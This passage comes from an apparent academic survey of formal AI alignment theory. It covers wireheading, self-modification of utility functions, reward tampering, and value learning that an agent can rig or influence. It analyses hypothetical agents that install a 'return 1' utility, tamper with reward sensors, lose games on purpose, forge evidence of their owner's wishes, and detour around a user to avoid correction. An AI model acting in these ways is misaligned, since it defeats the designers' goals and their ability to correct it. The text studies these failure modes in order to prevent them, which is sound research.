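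Everitt and Hutter also suggest a type of utility function that might keep this error small without anyone having to identify the sensors. It applies the same formula to every short segment of the agent's representation of the world and adds up the results. A happy person would then count equally wherever she lived, and a tampered sensor would affect only a few segments. This works only if the representation is laid out somewhat like the world, the designers care roughly equally about all parts of the world, and tampering affects only a small part of the representation. They say these assumptions need more research.

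### Acting on the model

A state-utility agent chooses actions based on its model's predictions, which may be wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example that if there is a pistol on the table and his model represents it as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He considers this kind of failure much simpler than wireheading, and any agent with a bad model is at risk of it.

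Hibbard's first step keeps only the most probable program, which adds a risk. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 51% chance that a new spray always cleans the floor and a 49% chance that it never does. An agent that averages over both possibilities values the spray at 0.51 and scrubbing at 0.9, so it scrubs. Hibbard's agent plans as if the more probable program were certain, so it values the spray at 1 and uses it. If the spray failed, the agent would learn from that, but some mistakes can't be undone. Averaging over many programs avoids this risk, but the designers then have to match their specification to each program's states.

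The agent also learns its model by predicting observations, but its utility may depend on something else. If dirt under the rug never affects anything the robot can observe, a program that leaves it out will predict equally well and may be shorter, in which case the robot will prefer it. A goal about that dirt then matches nothing in the model. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about belief states, which need to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal it.

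### The experience machine

Everitt and Hutter use a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick to illustrate how reward maximizers and state-utility agents differ. A machine offers you the most pleasant delusions possible, but you are useless to the real world while you are in it. They say that a reward maximizer would enter the machine and a state-utility agent would not.

Hibbard explains the refusal with his own motives. He cares about his dogs, and although he can't see them as he writes, he judges that they are happy because his model of the world has them resting in the kitchen. He wants to avoid delusions that would keep him from knowing how they really are. He is happy to watch a movie, though it also shows him things that aren't happening, because his model treats them as make-believe. In his 2013 note, he gives a similar reason for not taking up methamphetamine. His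 model predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he cares about both now.

A state-utility agent stays out of the machine only because it predicts that the things it values would go worse if it entered. Its utility function does not penalize delusion itself. If the household robot could hire a perfectly reliable cleaner to keep the room clean forever, its utility function would give it no reason to refuse the machine. A person might still refuse because she wants her life to be real. To represent her, designers would have to assign utility to her own contact with the world.

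An agent with utility over world states could also choose to enter the experience machine. Someone whose only goal is to feel pleasure has a goal about the state of the world, since her brain is part of the world, and she would enter. The thought experiment therefore doesn't cleanly separate utility over states from utility over experiences, because the choice depends on which states the utility function counts.

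It also tests only a choice that the agent makes with full knowledge of what the machine does. Wentworth writes that he may want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though he may never find out. A state utility can represent this wish because the agent needs only a probability for the outcome and never has to learn whether it happened. But if someone connected the agent to the machine while the agent was switched off, and the machine continued the agent's earlier history without a visible break, the agent would go on working to improve a house that it was no longer in.

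## Whether agents protect or change their own objective

Hibbard turned down methamphetamine because he judged a future on the drug by what he cares about now. An artificial agent could face a similar choice about its utility function, which is stored in memory that a capable robot might learn to access. The easiest way for the household robot to get a perfect daily score might be to install a new function that returns 1 whatever the state of the house.

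Schmidhuber built Hibbard's kind of judgment into the Gödel machine. The machine may rewrite any part of its code, including its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful according to its current utility function. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer, which plans with its current U, would also reject the new function, because installing it would lead to a history with a dirty room, and a well-designed U assigns that history a utility of 0.

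In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Later attempts to prove this showed that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it values its own future.

### When giving up the objective pays

An agent that judges the future by its present function doesn't always keep that function. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) studied agents that can change their own code in a world that can read the code but not alter it. They asked how such agents would respond to an offer they called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get more reward than it could earn in any other way if it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except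 some default action.

Suppose the robot's utility is the number of days on which the room is clean, and it has three days left. Cleaning works nine times in ten, so it expects 2.7 clean days. A cleaning company offers to keep the room spotless for all three days if the robot replaces its program with one that makes it stand still. The robot accepts because three clean days give more utility under its original objective, even though no agent will pursue that objective afterwards.

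The robot can't undo the trade if the company is lying. A robot that thinks the company is honest with probability p, and expects no clean days if it is lying, should accept only when 3p > 2.7, that is, when p > 0.9. The company also needs a way to check that the robot has changed its program, so it matters that Orseau and Ring let the world read the agent's code.

### Three ways to value a changed future

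*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose actions each have two parts. One is an ordinary action in the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will have from the next step on. In a second version of the model, the agent selects its next policy directly. The agent can make any change at any time, which is more than a real agent could do. If an agent with this much freedom leaves its objective alone, one with less freedom should too.

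The agent has to predict what it will do after a change, and it has to score the result. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that do this differently:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function and assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent also scores the future with its present function, but predicts that its later actions will come from the changed program.

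Let u₁ be the agent's present function, u₂ the one it installs in the first step, and h₁ the history after that step. The agents maximize the expected values of these sums:

```
hedonistic   u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + …   present policy picks later actions
ignorant     u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + …   present policy picks later actions
realistic    u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + …   installed policy picks later actions
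```

Now suppose the robot can install the function that always returns 1 while it cleans on the first of its three days. Nothing it does afterwards makes any difference to the new function, so suppose it stands idle for the other two days. Without discounting, the values are:

| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of installing "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 2.7 | 3 | Installs it |
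| Ignorant | 2.7 | 2.7 | Either |
| Realistic | 2.7 | 0.9 | Keeps its function |

The hedonistic robot gets a perfect score for all three days, though the room is clean on only about one of them. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in any environment, it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to always install a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. The result also holds for a version that correctly predicts its own later behavior, because that agent still scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.

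Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to "return 1". It then has no reason to play well, and may only need to stop anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, it becomes a survival agent, like the reward maximizer with a delusion box. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

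The ignorant robot is indifferent to installing the new function. It would be equally indifferent to damaging its own circuits if that didn't affect its other plans. Everitt and colleagues say that designers typically produce ignorant agents when they assume, as AIXI's theory does, that actions can never affect the agent itself.

### What the theorem guarantees

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is exactly optimal by the realistic measure, every action it later takes will be optimal by its original utility function, no matter how it has modified its own policy.

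The proof is by induction over time steps. Suppose the agent acts optimally today and is considering a new policy that would respond badly to some observation tomorrow. Because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, this one bad response makes the new policy's expected value lower than the old one's, so the agent won't switch. Any policy it does adopt will therefore act optimally tomorrow, and the same argument applies to each later step.

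The theorem assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depends on its record of self-modification. The assumption about beliefs excludes the cleaning company, because the company's behavior depends on which program the robot is running. The assumption about utility means that designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the function. Such a penalty could also discourage useful changes, like replacing slow code with faster code that does the same thing.

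The agent also has to know which of its actions will modify it, and how. A real agent would have to learn this, perhaps after modifying itself by accident, and Everitt and colleagues name this as the next problem to work on.

Even under these assumptions, the guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own behavior can lead to. If the robot would never cover its camera, it may adopt a policy that would smash the dishes after covering the camera. This doesn't lower its expected utility, because it expects never to be in that situation. The theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the information that reaches the utility function, so the chess agent might leave its function alone and hack the chessboard program.

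Hibbard had proved a weaker result in the paper that introduced model-based utility functions, which is that the agent can never do strictly better by switching to another policy. If switching were strictly better after some history, the other policy would still be strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But Hibbard's agent is defined to make the best available choice after every history, so no policy can beat it after that observation.

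Hibbard's proof assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He gives a practical reason for the last condition, which is that a change that gains nothing isn't worth the effort. The condition affects the ignorant robot because it values both options at 2.7. Under Hibbard's rule the robot keeps its function, but if it settled ties by tossing a coin, it would install "return 1" half the time.

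Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself, which is true even of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties. They argue that this is more relevant to safety, because designers need to know that things can't go wrong.

Hibbard also considers whether an agent that protects itself in this way would refuse to improve its beliefs. The agent can't recognize the advantage of a better world model in advance, because it would have to evaluate that model using its current model's predictions. Instead, it compares models by how well they explain its past observations. In formal agent theory, a fixed agent already learns this way, so this learning doesn't count as self-modification.

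### Tampering with a reward function

In many reinforcement learning systems, a program called the implemented reward function calculates the reward, often on a computer near the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use a bug like this to set its own score.

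Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna study the problem in another version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. The reward at each step is:

```
reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)
```

Each Θ is either +1 or −1. The designers made a mistake, so the reward function initially favors rocks. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both values. Two other tiles let the agent flip the values itself.

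A standard reward maximizer sets both numbers to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives a reward of 2 per step, while its designers intended a reward of 1 − 1 = 0. The agent values the future hedonistically, because each step's reward comes from whatever reward function is running at that step.

Tampering in this sense includes avoiding a correction, even if the agent never changes the reward function itself. The designers expect the function to end up correct as long as the agent doesn't touch those tiles or walk around the user, and an agent that breaks either condition is tampering.

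The first remedy, which the paper traces to Schmidhuber, is current-reward-function optimization. The agent scores its whole predicted future with the reward function it has now. If S₂ and S₃ are the next two states of the grid, and Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃ are the settings of the reward function at the first three steps, the objective changes as follows:

```
standard agent:                            R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …
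current-reward-function optimization:      R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …
```

With this change, the agent no longer gains anything by setting both numbers to +1. It may still care who controls those numbers later, because they determine what its future self will do. The result depends on whether the agent takes this into account when it plans.

### Resisting correction or ignoring it

Suppose the present reward function gives the agent 1 for each step it spends on rocks. The agent has ten steps left, and the detour around the user would take two of them. If it walks over the user's tile, it will then work on diamonds, for which the present function gives zero or negative reward.

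An agent that plans for changes to its reward function expects 8 from the detour and about 0 from the direct path over the user's tile, so it takes the detour. An agent that ignores such changes assumes it will keep collecting rocks whatever the user does. It expects 8 from the detour and 10 from the direct path, so it takes the direct path. The user then corrects it, and it starts collecting diamonds.

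| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its later actions to follow | Behavior in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximizer | The reward function at each step | Whatever earns most reward | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Plans for changes | The present reward function | The reward function at each step | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
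| Ignores changes | The present reward function | The present reward function | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The agent that plans for changes is the realistic agent from the 2016 paper. Protecting its objective is valuable if the objective is right, since it would also guard against accidental changes. But it protects a wrong objective just as carefully. Everitt and colleagues had already acknowledged that this conflicts with corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from one's designers, because a realistic agent would resist attempts to change a badly specified utility function.

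It may also remove other things its designers wanted. For example, designers often make a learning agent take occasional random actions so that it explores. These actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may turn itself into one that doesn't explore. If designers intend to replace the utility function as the agent learns more about their wishes, the agent has a similar reason to stop that learning.

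The agent that ignores changes is inconsistent over time, meaning that its later actions contradict its earlier plans. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. The agent that plans for changes avoids this wasted effort by preventing the user from correcting it.

This second agent predicts and scores the future the same way the ignorant agent does. Because this kind of agent doesn't account for the effects of a change, it was dangerous when it could damage its own program, but it is easy to correct here. In both cases the agent is indifferent to the change, so the outcome depends on what lies on its path. If the user stood two steps off the direct route, the agent would expect 8 from visiting the user and 10 from going straight to the rocks, so it would skip the user and never be corrected.

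In the paper on reward tampering, the choice of agent therefore depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Designers may also make this choice without noticing. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, so some variants may plan for changes to the reward function. Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the best action by its current estimates, so it may ignore those changes.

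The claim that an agent has no reason to influence its reward function if it ignores changes to that function relies on two assumptions. The function must be private, meaning that it can't directly affect the rest of the world, and it must score only states of the world, without regard to later versions of the function. If other agents can read the function, an agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate, which resembles accepting the cleaning company's offer.

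For the agent that plans for changes, the paper adds a third assumption, that the reward function carries no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise, this agent might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. Under all three assumptions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the function is to preserve it.

### Agents that make mistakes

The 2016 theorem requires an agent that always chooses the best action. In 2021 Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak showed that it doesn't extend to agents with bounded rationality, whose choices or beliefs are imperfect. If an agent sometimes takes an action slightly worse than the best one, the ability to modify itself can make its performance deteriorate exponentially.

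For example, suppose the robot can earn a utility of up to 1 per day and discounts each later day by a factor of 0.9, so its whole future is worth at most 10. It accepts any option within 0.01 of the best. A new program affects only tomorrow onwards, which the robot discounts by 0.9, so it can accept a program that is worse than the best by 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. That program can behave perfectly tomorrow and lose the whole 0.011 through its choice of the next program, which can then be worse than the best by about 0.012.

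After k replacements, the shortfall can reach 0.01/0.9^k. This limit passes 10, the value of the whole future, at the 66th replacement, by which time the robot may be doing nothing useful. Discounted back to the first day, the shortfall is never more than 0.01, because discounting offsets its growth. A robot that could not modify itself and always stayed within 0.01 of the best option would never face a shortfall larger than 0.01.

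This is a worst case, and the calculation gives the robot no reason to prefer bad replacements. How much the designers lose also depends on how they discount the future. They lose only 0.01 if they discount it exactly as the robot does, but they could lose nearly everything if they care about the house two months from now as much as they care about it today.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak found that three other kinds of imperfection don't grow in this way: a utility function that doesn't quite match human values, an inaccurate model of the environment and the wrong discount factor. The 2016 theorem helps explain the first case. An agent that perfectly maximizes a slightly wrong utility function will preserve that function, so the error stays the same size.

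Schmidhuber's requirement of proof is one way to stop small losses from adding up, because an agent that adopts only provable improvements can't accept a program that is a little worse. But the new program will also approve changes on the basis of proofs, including ones that nobody has found yet. To trust it, the agent has to reason about whether its own standard of proof is reliable, and mathematical logic limits how far a consistent system can do this.

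Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied this difficulty in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, using a model similar to Orseau and Ring's. If the agent's reasoning about its successors is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent, and the agent may approve obviously bad changes. If the reasoning is too weak, the agent can't approve even obviously good ones.

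## Agents that learn their utility function

If an agent may resist later corrections to its utility function, its designers need to get that function right before they switch the agent on. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey proposed leaving the agent uncertain about which utility function is right and letting it learn from experience. He called such an agent a value learner.

The designers give a value learner a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule P(U | h), which states how probable each candidate is after a history h. For an agent that acts for m steps, the recursion is the same as for the observation-utility maximizer except in its last line:

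```
v(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)     if h is m steps long
```

To evaluate a plan, the agent scores each complete history with a weighted average of the candidate utility functions. It weights each function by the probability it would assign to that function after the history, rather than by its current probability.

Suppose the household robot's owner wants the floor either scrubbed or, if she has just varnished it, left alone. The robot gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, and it can find out which is right from a note on the fridge. Scrubbing works nine times in ten, and leaving the floor alone always works. If the robot reads the note, its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. Without the note, its best option is to leave the floor alone, with an expected utility of 0.5. So it reads the note, although nobody programmed it to care about finding out what she wants.

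Since the candidate utility functions and the rule P(U | h) are fixed in advance, the expression in the last line is itself a fixed function of the history. Mathematically, a value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with an unusual utility function. That function could still assign high utility to the wrong histories, so the choice of rule matters a lot.

### Can the agent choose what it learns?

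The robot would do slightly better if the note told it to leave the floor alone, because that goal is easier. Dewey claimed that an agent whose probabilities obey the axioms can't deliberately raise the probability of an easy goal. His claim rests on a basic fact about probability:

```
Σₒ P(o | ha) · P(U | hao) = P(U | ha)
```

The agent's expected probability for U after its next observation equals its current probability. The robot expects the note to move its belief to 0 or 1, but the average over those outcomes is still 0.5.

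Suppose the robot can throw the note away unread and write its own, saying that the floor should be left alone. If its beliefs obey the equation, it knows that a note it wrote itself is no evidence of what the owner wants. But if the designers wrote P(U | h) as a simple rule under which the robot believes whatever the note says, the robot will correctly predict what its forged note will say and still believe it.

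| Robot's plan | Average probability, afterwards, that she wants the floor left alone | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Read her note | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Forge a note, knowing that it is no evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forge a note and believe it | 1 | 1 |

The robot that believes its own forgery has sensible predictions and consistent beliefs about utility, but the two are incompatible. Dewey's claim holds only if both come from a single joint distribution over observations and utility functions. His recursion uses ρ for the predictions and P(U | h) for the beliefs about utility, but doesn't require them to be compatible.

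A single joint distribution isn't enough either, because the right-hand side of the equation, P(U | ha), still contains the action. The designers could write a coherent distribution in which whichever chore the robot starts is the right one. The robot could then make the easy goal certain by starting on it. To rule this out, P(U | ha) has to equal P(U | h), which means that the choice of an action isn't evidence about the right utility function. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where you should learn whether there is any from seeing inside, not from deciding to look.

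### A chess player that loses on purpose

Everitt and Hutter's paper on value reinforcement learning shows what happens when the two sets of beliefs disagree. Their agent learns its utility function from reward. A judge sees the state of the world, s, and sends a reward equal to the state's true utility, but the agent's sensor may alter the reward before the agent observes it.

The agent's predictions, B, cover which states its actions lead to and which rewards it will receive, including rewards from a tampered sensor. Under its beliefs about utility, C, every reward it receives is the true utility of the current state. The designers could merge B and C by specifying how the sensor distorts the reward in each state. To do this, they would have to recognize a tampered sensor inside the agent's representation of the world, which Everitt and Hutter fear is too hard in most cases.

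The agent takes one action and receives one reward. Its value for an action a is:

```
V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) Σ_r B(r | s) Σ_u C(u | s, r) · u(s)
```

In their example, the agent plays chess and can either keep the game neutral or lose it. It can also set its sensor to report whatever it likes. It considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
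|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, which is the true one | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses the game with its sensor fixed at 1, it still receives a reward of 1. Only u₂ assigns a value of 1 to a lost position, so the agent becomes certain that u₂ is right and that losing was worth 1.

| Action | Reward that arrives | Probability of u₂ afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral, sensor honest | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
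| Lose, sensor honest | −1 (chance 2/3) or 1 (chance 1/3) | 0 or 1 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent prefers to lose and tamper, even though it starts out believing that losing is probably bad. The average probability of u₂ rises from 1/3 to 1 because B and C assign different probabilities to the reward. Under B, a reward of 1 is certain once the agent has tampered with the sensor, but under C its probability is only 1/3, so receiving it is strong evidence for u₂.

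Everitt and Hutter prove that this learner always has the same value function as a reward maximizer. Once the agent has seen state s and reward r, C rules out every utility function that gives s any value other than r. All the functions that remain give s the value r, so their average is also r:

```
Σ_u C(u | s, r) · u(s) = r
V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) Σ_r B(r | s) · r
```

The second line is the expected reward. The average is defined only if the pool contains at least one utility function that fits the reward. The agent updates its beliefs about the utility functions in the pool by Bayes' rule, but it makes exactly the same choices as an agent that cares only about the reward signal.

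### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to, B and C give each reward the same probability. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, since both give a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3. Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 is not allowed, because B gives that reward a probability of 1 and C gives it 1/3.

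For actions that pass, the value function becomes much simpler. Replacing B(r | s) with C(r | s) cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule:

```
Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)
V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) Σ_u C(u) · u(s)
```

The reward has dropped out of the formula. The agent values each state by its present beliefs about utility, so it can't gain by changing the reward signal. In the chess example, staying neutral is worth 0 and losing is worth −1/3, so the agent no longer wants to lose. The designers don't have to list which actions count as tampering, because the agent can check the condition using its own probabilities.

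They tested this in a toy model with 20 states, combining five conditions of the world with four of the sensor. The sensor could be honest, flip the sign of the reward, always report −3 or always report 3. Rewards ranged from −3 to 3, and the pool contained ten utility functions. The reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. Under most settings, only states with an honest sensor passed the constrained learner's test. This confirms the calculation but tests little else, because they constructed the agent's predictions, let it move directly to any state and supplied two states with honest sensors, from which it worked out C.

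The theorem removes the incentive to tamper, but some tampering still passes the test. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a sensor that flips the sign of every reward. With probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, this change passes only in the neutral position, where the reward is 0. If u₁ and u₂ were equally likely, it would also pass in the lost position, because the agent would consider rewards of −1 and 1 equally likely with or without the flip. An agent that flipped its sensor and lost would then settle on the wrong utility function. Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately changes them, so an agent with nothing to gain from tampering would not do it.

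They also admit larger gaps. The result covers only a single action and a single reward, and they don't know how to build matching distributions B and C in general, or how much a slight mismatch would matter. The test is also so strict that every action could fail it if each carried a one-in-a-million risk of a broken sensor, yet the theorem assumes that at least one passes. They suggest relaxing the test by checking the condition on average over states.

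The pool of candidate utility functions can cause a problem if it includes the function that equals the sensor's reading, because no reward, whether accurate or tampered with, could be evidence against that function. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may start with too little weight to matter. They expect related methods, such as learning utilities by watching people act or by asking for advice, to have the same weakness, since an agent can also tamper with what it sees people do.

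### Present values and future values

Everitt and Hutter could have built an agent that maximizes the simplified formula directly. If C never changed, this agent would never learn. If C changed after each reward, the agent's objective would change too, and it would have a reason to prevent this, like the realistic agents that protect their goals.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, works through this problem with an agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to baking cakes being the right goal and 0.5 to killing people being the right goal. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. Each cake or death is worth 1 if it serves the right goal.

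If the agent asks whether cake or death is good, it will follow the answer. Suppose it judges the outcomes by its current values, which are split evenly between the two. A cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking has an expected value of 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking. An agent that judges each future by the values it would have there expects 1 if the answer is cake and 3 if the answer is death. Asking is then worth 2 on average, which is more than 1.5, so this agent asks.

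| Agent | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Judges by its present values, doesn't know the answer | 1 | 1.5 |
| Judges by its future values, doesn't know the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| Judges by its future values, knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the agent has worked out that its programmers will say "cake". Its beliefs about what is right stay at 0.5 unless it hears their answer, so the agent avoids hearing it and causes three deaths. If cake had been the easier goal, the agent would have given up some utility to get the answer. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection.

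Armstrong's remedy, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, is that no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" if it asks must already believe that cake is the right answer, so it expects a utility of 1 whether it asks or not. Everitt and Hutter's constraint enforces a version of the same principle.

Armstrong found that this condition isn't sufficient. Suppose the agent can produce three units of an easy goal or one unit of a hard goal. It doesn't yet know which goal is the easy one, but it will find out before acting. If it doesn't ask which goal is right, it can pursue the easy one and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it knows the answer will be the hard goal, so it expects only 1. The agent therefore avoids asking, even though asking favors neither cake nor death on average and so meets the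 condition. To prevent this, Armstrong requires the probabilities to be conserved given any fact. For example, given that death is the easy option, the agent must already be certain that death is wrong before it asks.

He doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this requirement and suspects that it may be too strong to be useful. He also criticizes Dewey for sometimes failing to distinguish between worlds that look the same to the agent, as with the household robot and the contractors.

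Armstrong's more practical design drops probabilities over utility functions and makes the agent indifferent to a change. When the agent receives a signal to switch from u to v, it adds a constant to its new utility that compensates for the switch:

```
new utility = v − (expected v after the switch) + (expected u without the switch)
```

If the robot expects 2.7 from cleaning and would expect 5 from gardening, its utility after the switch is v − 5 + 2.7, where v is the gardening utility. It expects 2.7 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking the signal or by sending it to itself. After the switch it acts just as a robot with utility v would, because adding a constant to its utility doesn't change its choices.

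Indifference has drawbacks. Just before the switch, the robot would destroy the garden to make the floor slightly cleaner, because the compensation would make up for the loss. It also has no reason to protect the mechanism that receives the signal, and it might build other agents without such a mechanism.

### Rigging and influencing

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, distinguish two ways in which an agent that learns its objective while pursuing it can manipulate what it learns. They call the objective a reward function, but the agent evaluates it on its complete history, so it is a utility function in the sense used here.

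A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy does not change the utility function it expects to end up with, averaged over everything it might observe. It is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which utility function is right, or how likely each is, so the agent learns its utility function only by finding out which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

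Their example is a child choosing between two careers. The child can ask either parent and will treat the answer as final. A career in banking is worth 10 if banking is the right goal, and a career in medicine is worth 1 if medicine is. Whether the child can manipulate the learning depends on what the parents would say:

| What the child knows beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Can the child rig it? | Can the child influence it? |
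|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | No |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, only one of the two properties holds. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing which parent to ask, because each parent is equally likely to give either answer. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career is banking if the child asks the mother and medicine if the child asks the father, so facts about the world alone don't determine the right career.

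In a chess example, an agent tosses a coin to decide whether it plays white or black, and it wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it does, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so it can't rig the process. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so it swaps its goal. The sign-flipping sensor in Everitt and Hutter's example has the same structure. Armstrong's stricter condition from 2015 would rule out both, since the swap changes what the agent wants given that the coin lands heads.

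Rigging can even make an agent choose an action that is worse under every utility function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child still asks her and gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the mother scores 1 lower than asking the father under both utility functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that any riggable process would lead to it under some relabeling of the utility functions.

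They also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected utility functions, and so the same optimal behavior, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. However, the equivalent process can give the child a goal that neither parent intended. For the middle row of the table, the right function under that process is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's when both parents would answer "banker", and an equal mixture of the two when they would disagree. Averaging these after the mother says "banker" gives exactly the banker's function.

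### Asking what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a general way to make learning uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximize the utility function that she will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can forge the letter and write its own function. If she instead tells it to maximize the function she would have written had she never switched it on, forging the letter doesn't help, because a forgery is no evidence of what she would have written. In general, the designers choose a fixed default policy, and the agent maximizes the function it would have learned by following that policy.

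One experiment compared this design with an ordinary learner on a small grid. The agent can collect money, which is worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and the father is nearer than the mother. The default policy is to ask the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true score | Counterfactual learner's score |
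|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say, but it still walks over to her because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids them. It expects 4.9 because it still gives banking a probability of 0.5.

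The agents in these experiments know exactly how likely each pair of answers is. A real agent would need a model good enough to predict what someone would have said in a situation that never happened. The designers would have to define "asking" and "mother" in terms of that model, so they would again face the difficulty of writing goals before the model exists.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes another approach, in which the agent's objective is the function its user intends and the user's feedback is only evidence about that function. By definition, this agent can't tamper with its objective. How much the agent can learn from this evidence, and what changes when the user cooperates with it, are separate problems.

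Both routes require the designers to decide what counts as evidence before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. But people may want to modify it when they discover that they have made a mistake, so protecting the process against manipulation partly limits their ability to correct it.

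### Later work

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) reports the closest practical test. The agent learns a model of its reward from initial experiences that contain no cheating. When a new experience brings a reward the model didn't predict, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It then scores both resulting policies with its current estimate of long-run reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

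In four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, this agent performed about as well as one trained on the true objective, while ordinary learners exploited the flawed reward. One of the grid worlds contains something close to a delusion box, a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. In that test, the agent was given an accurate model of the world with which to score its options, so the result doesn't show that it could have recognized the delusion by itself. The grid worlds also needed a safe version, without the opportunity to cheat, to supply the starting experiences.

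Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimate is never wrong by more than ε, learning from an accepted experience can't make its forecast performance more than 2ε worse than it would otherwise have been. A less accurate estimate therefore gives weaker protection. The agent also judges the future by its present values, like the agent that refuses to ask about cake, so it could reject a legitimate change to its reward if the change conflicted with what it had learned.

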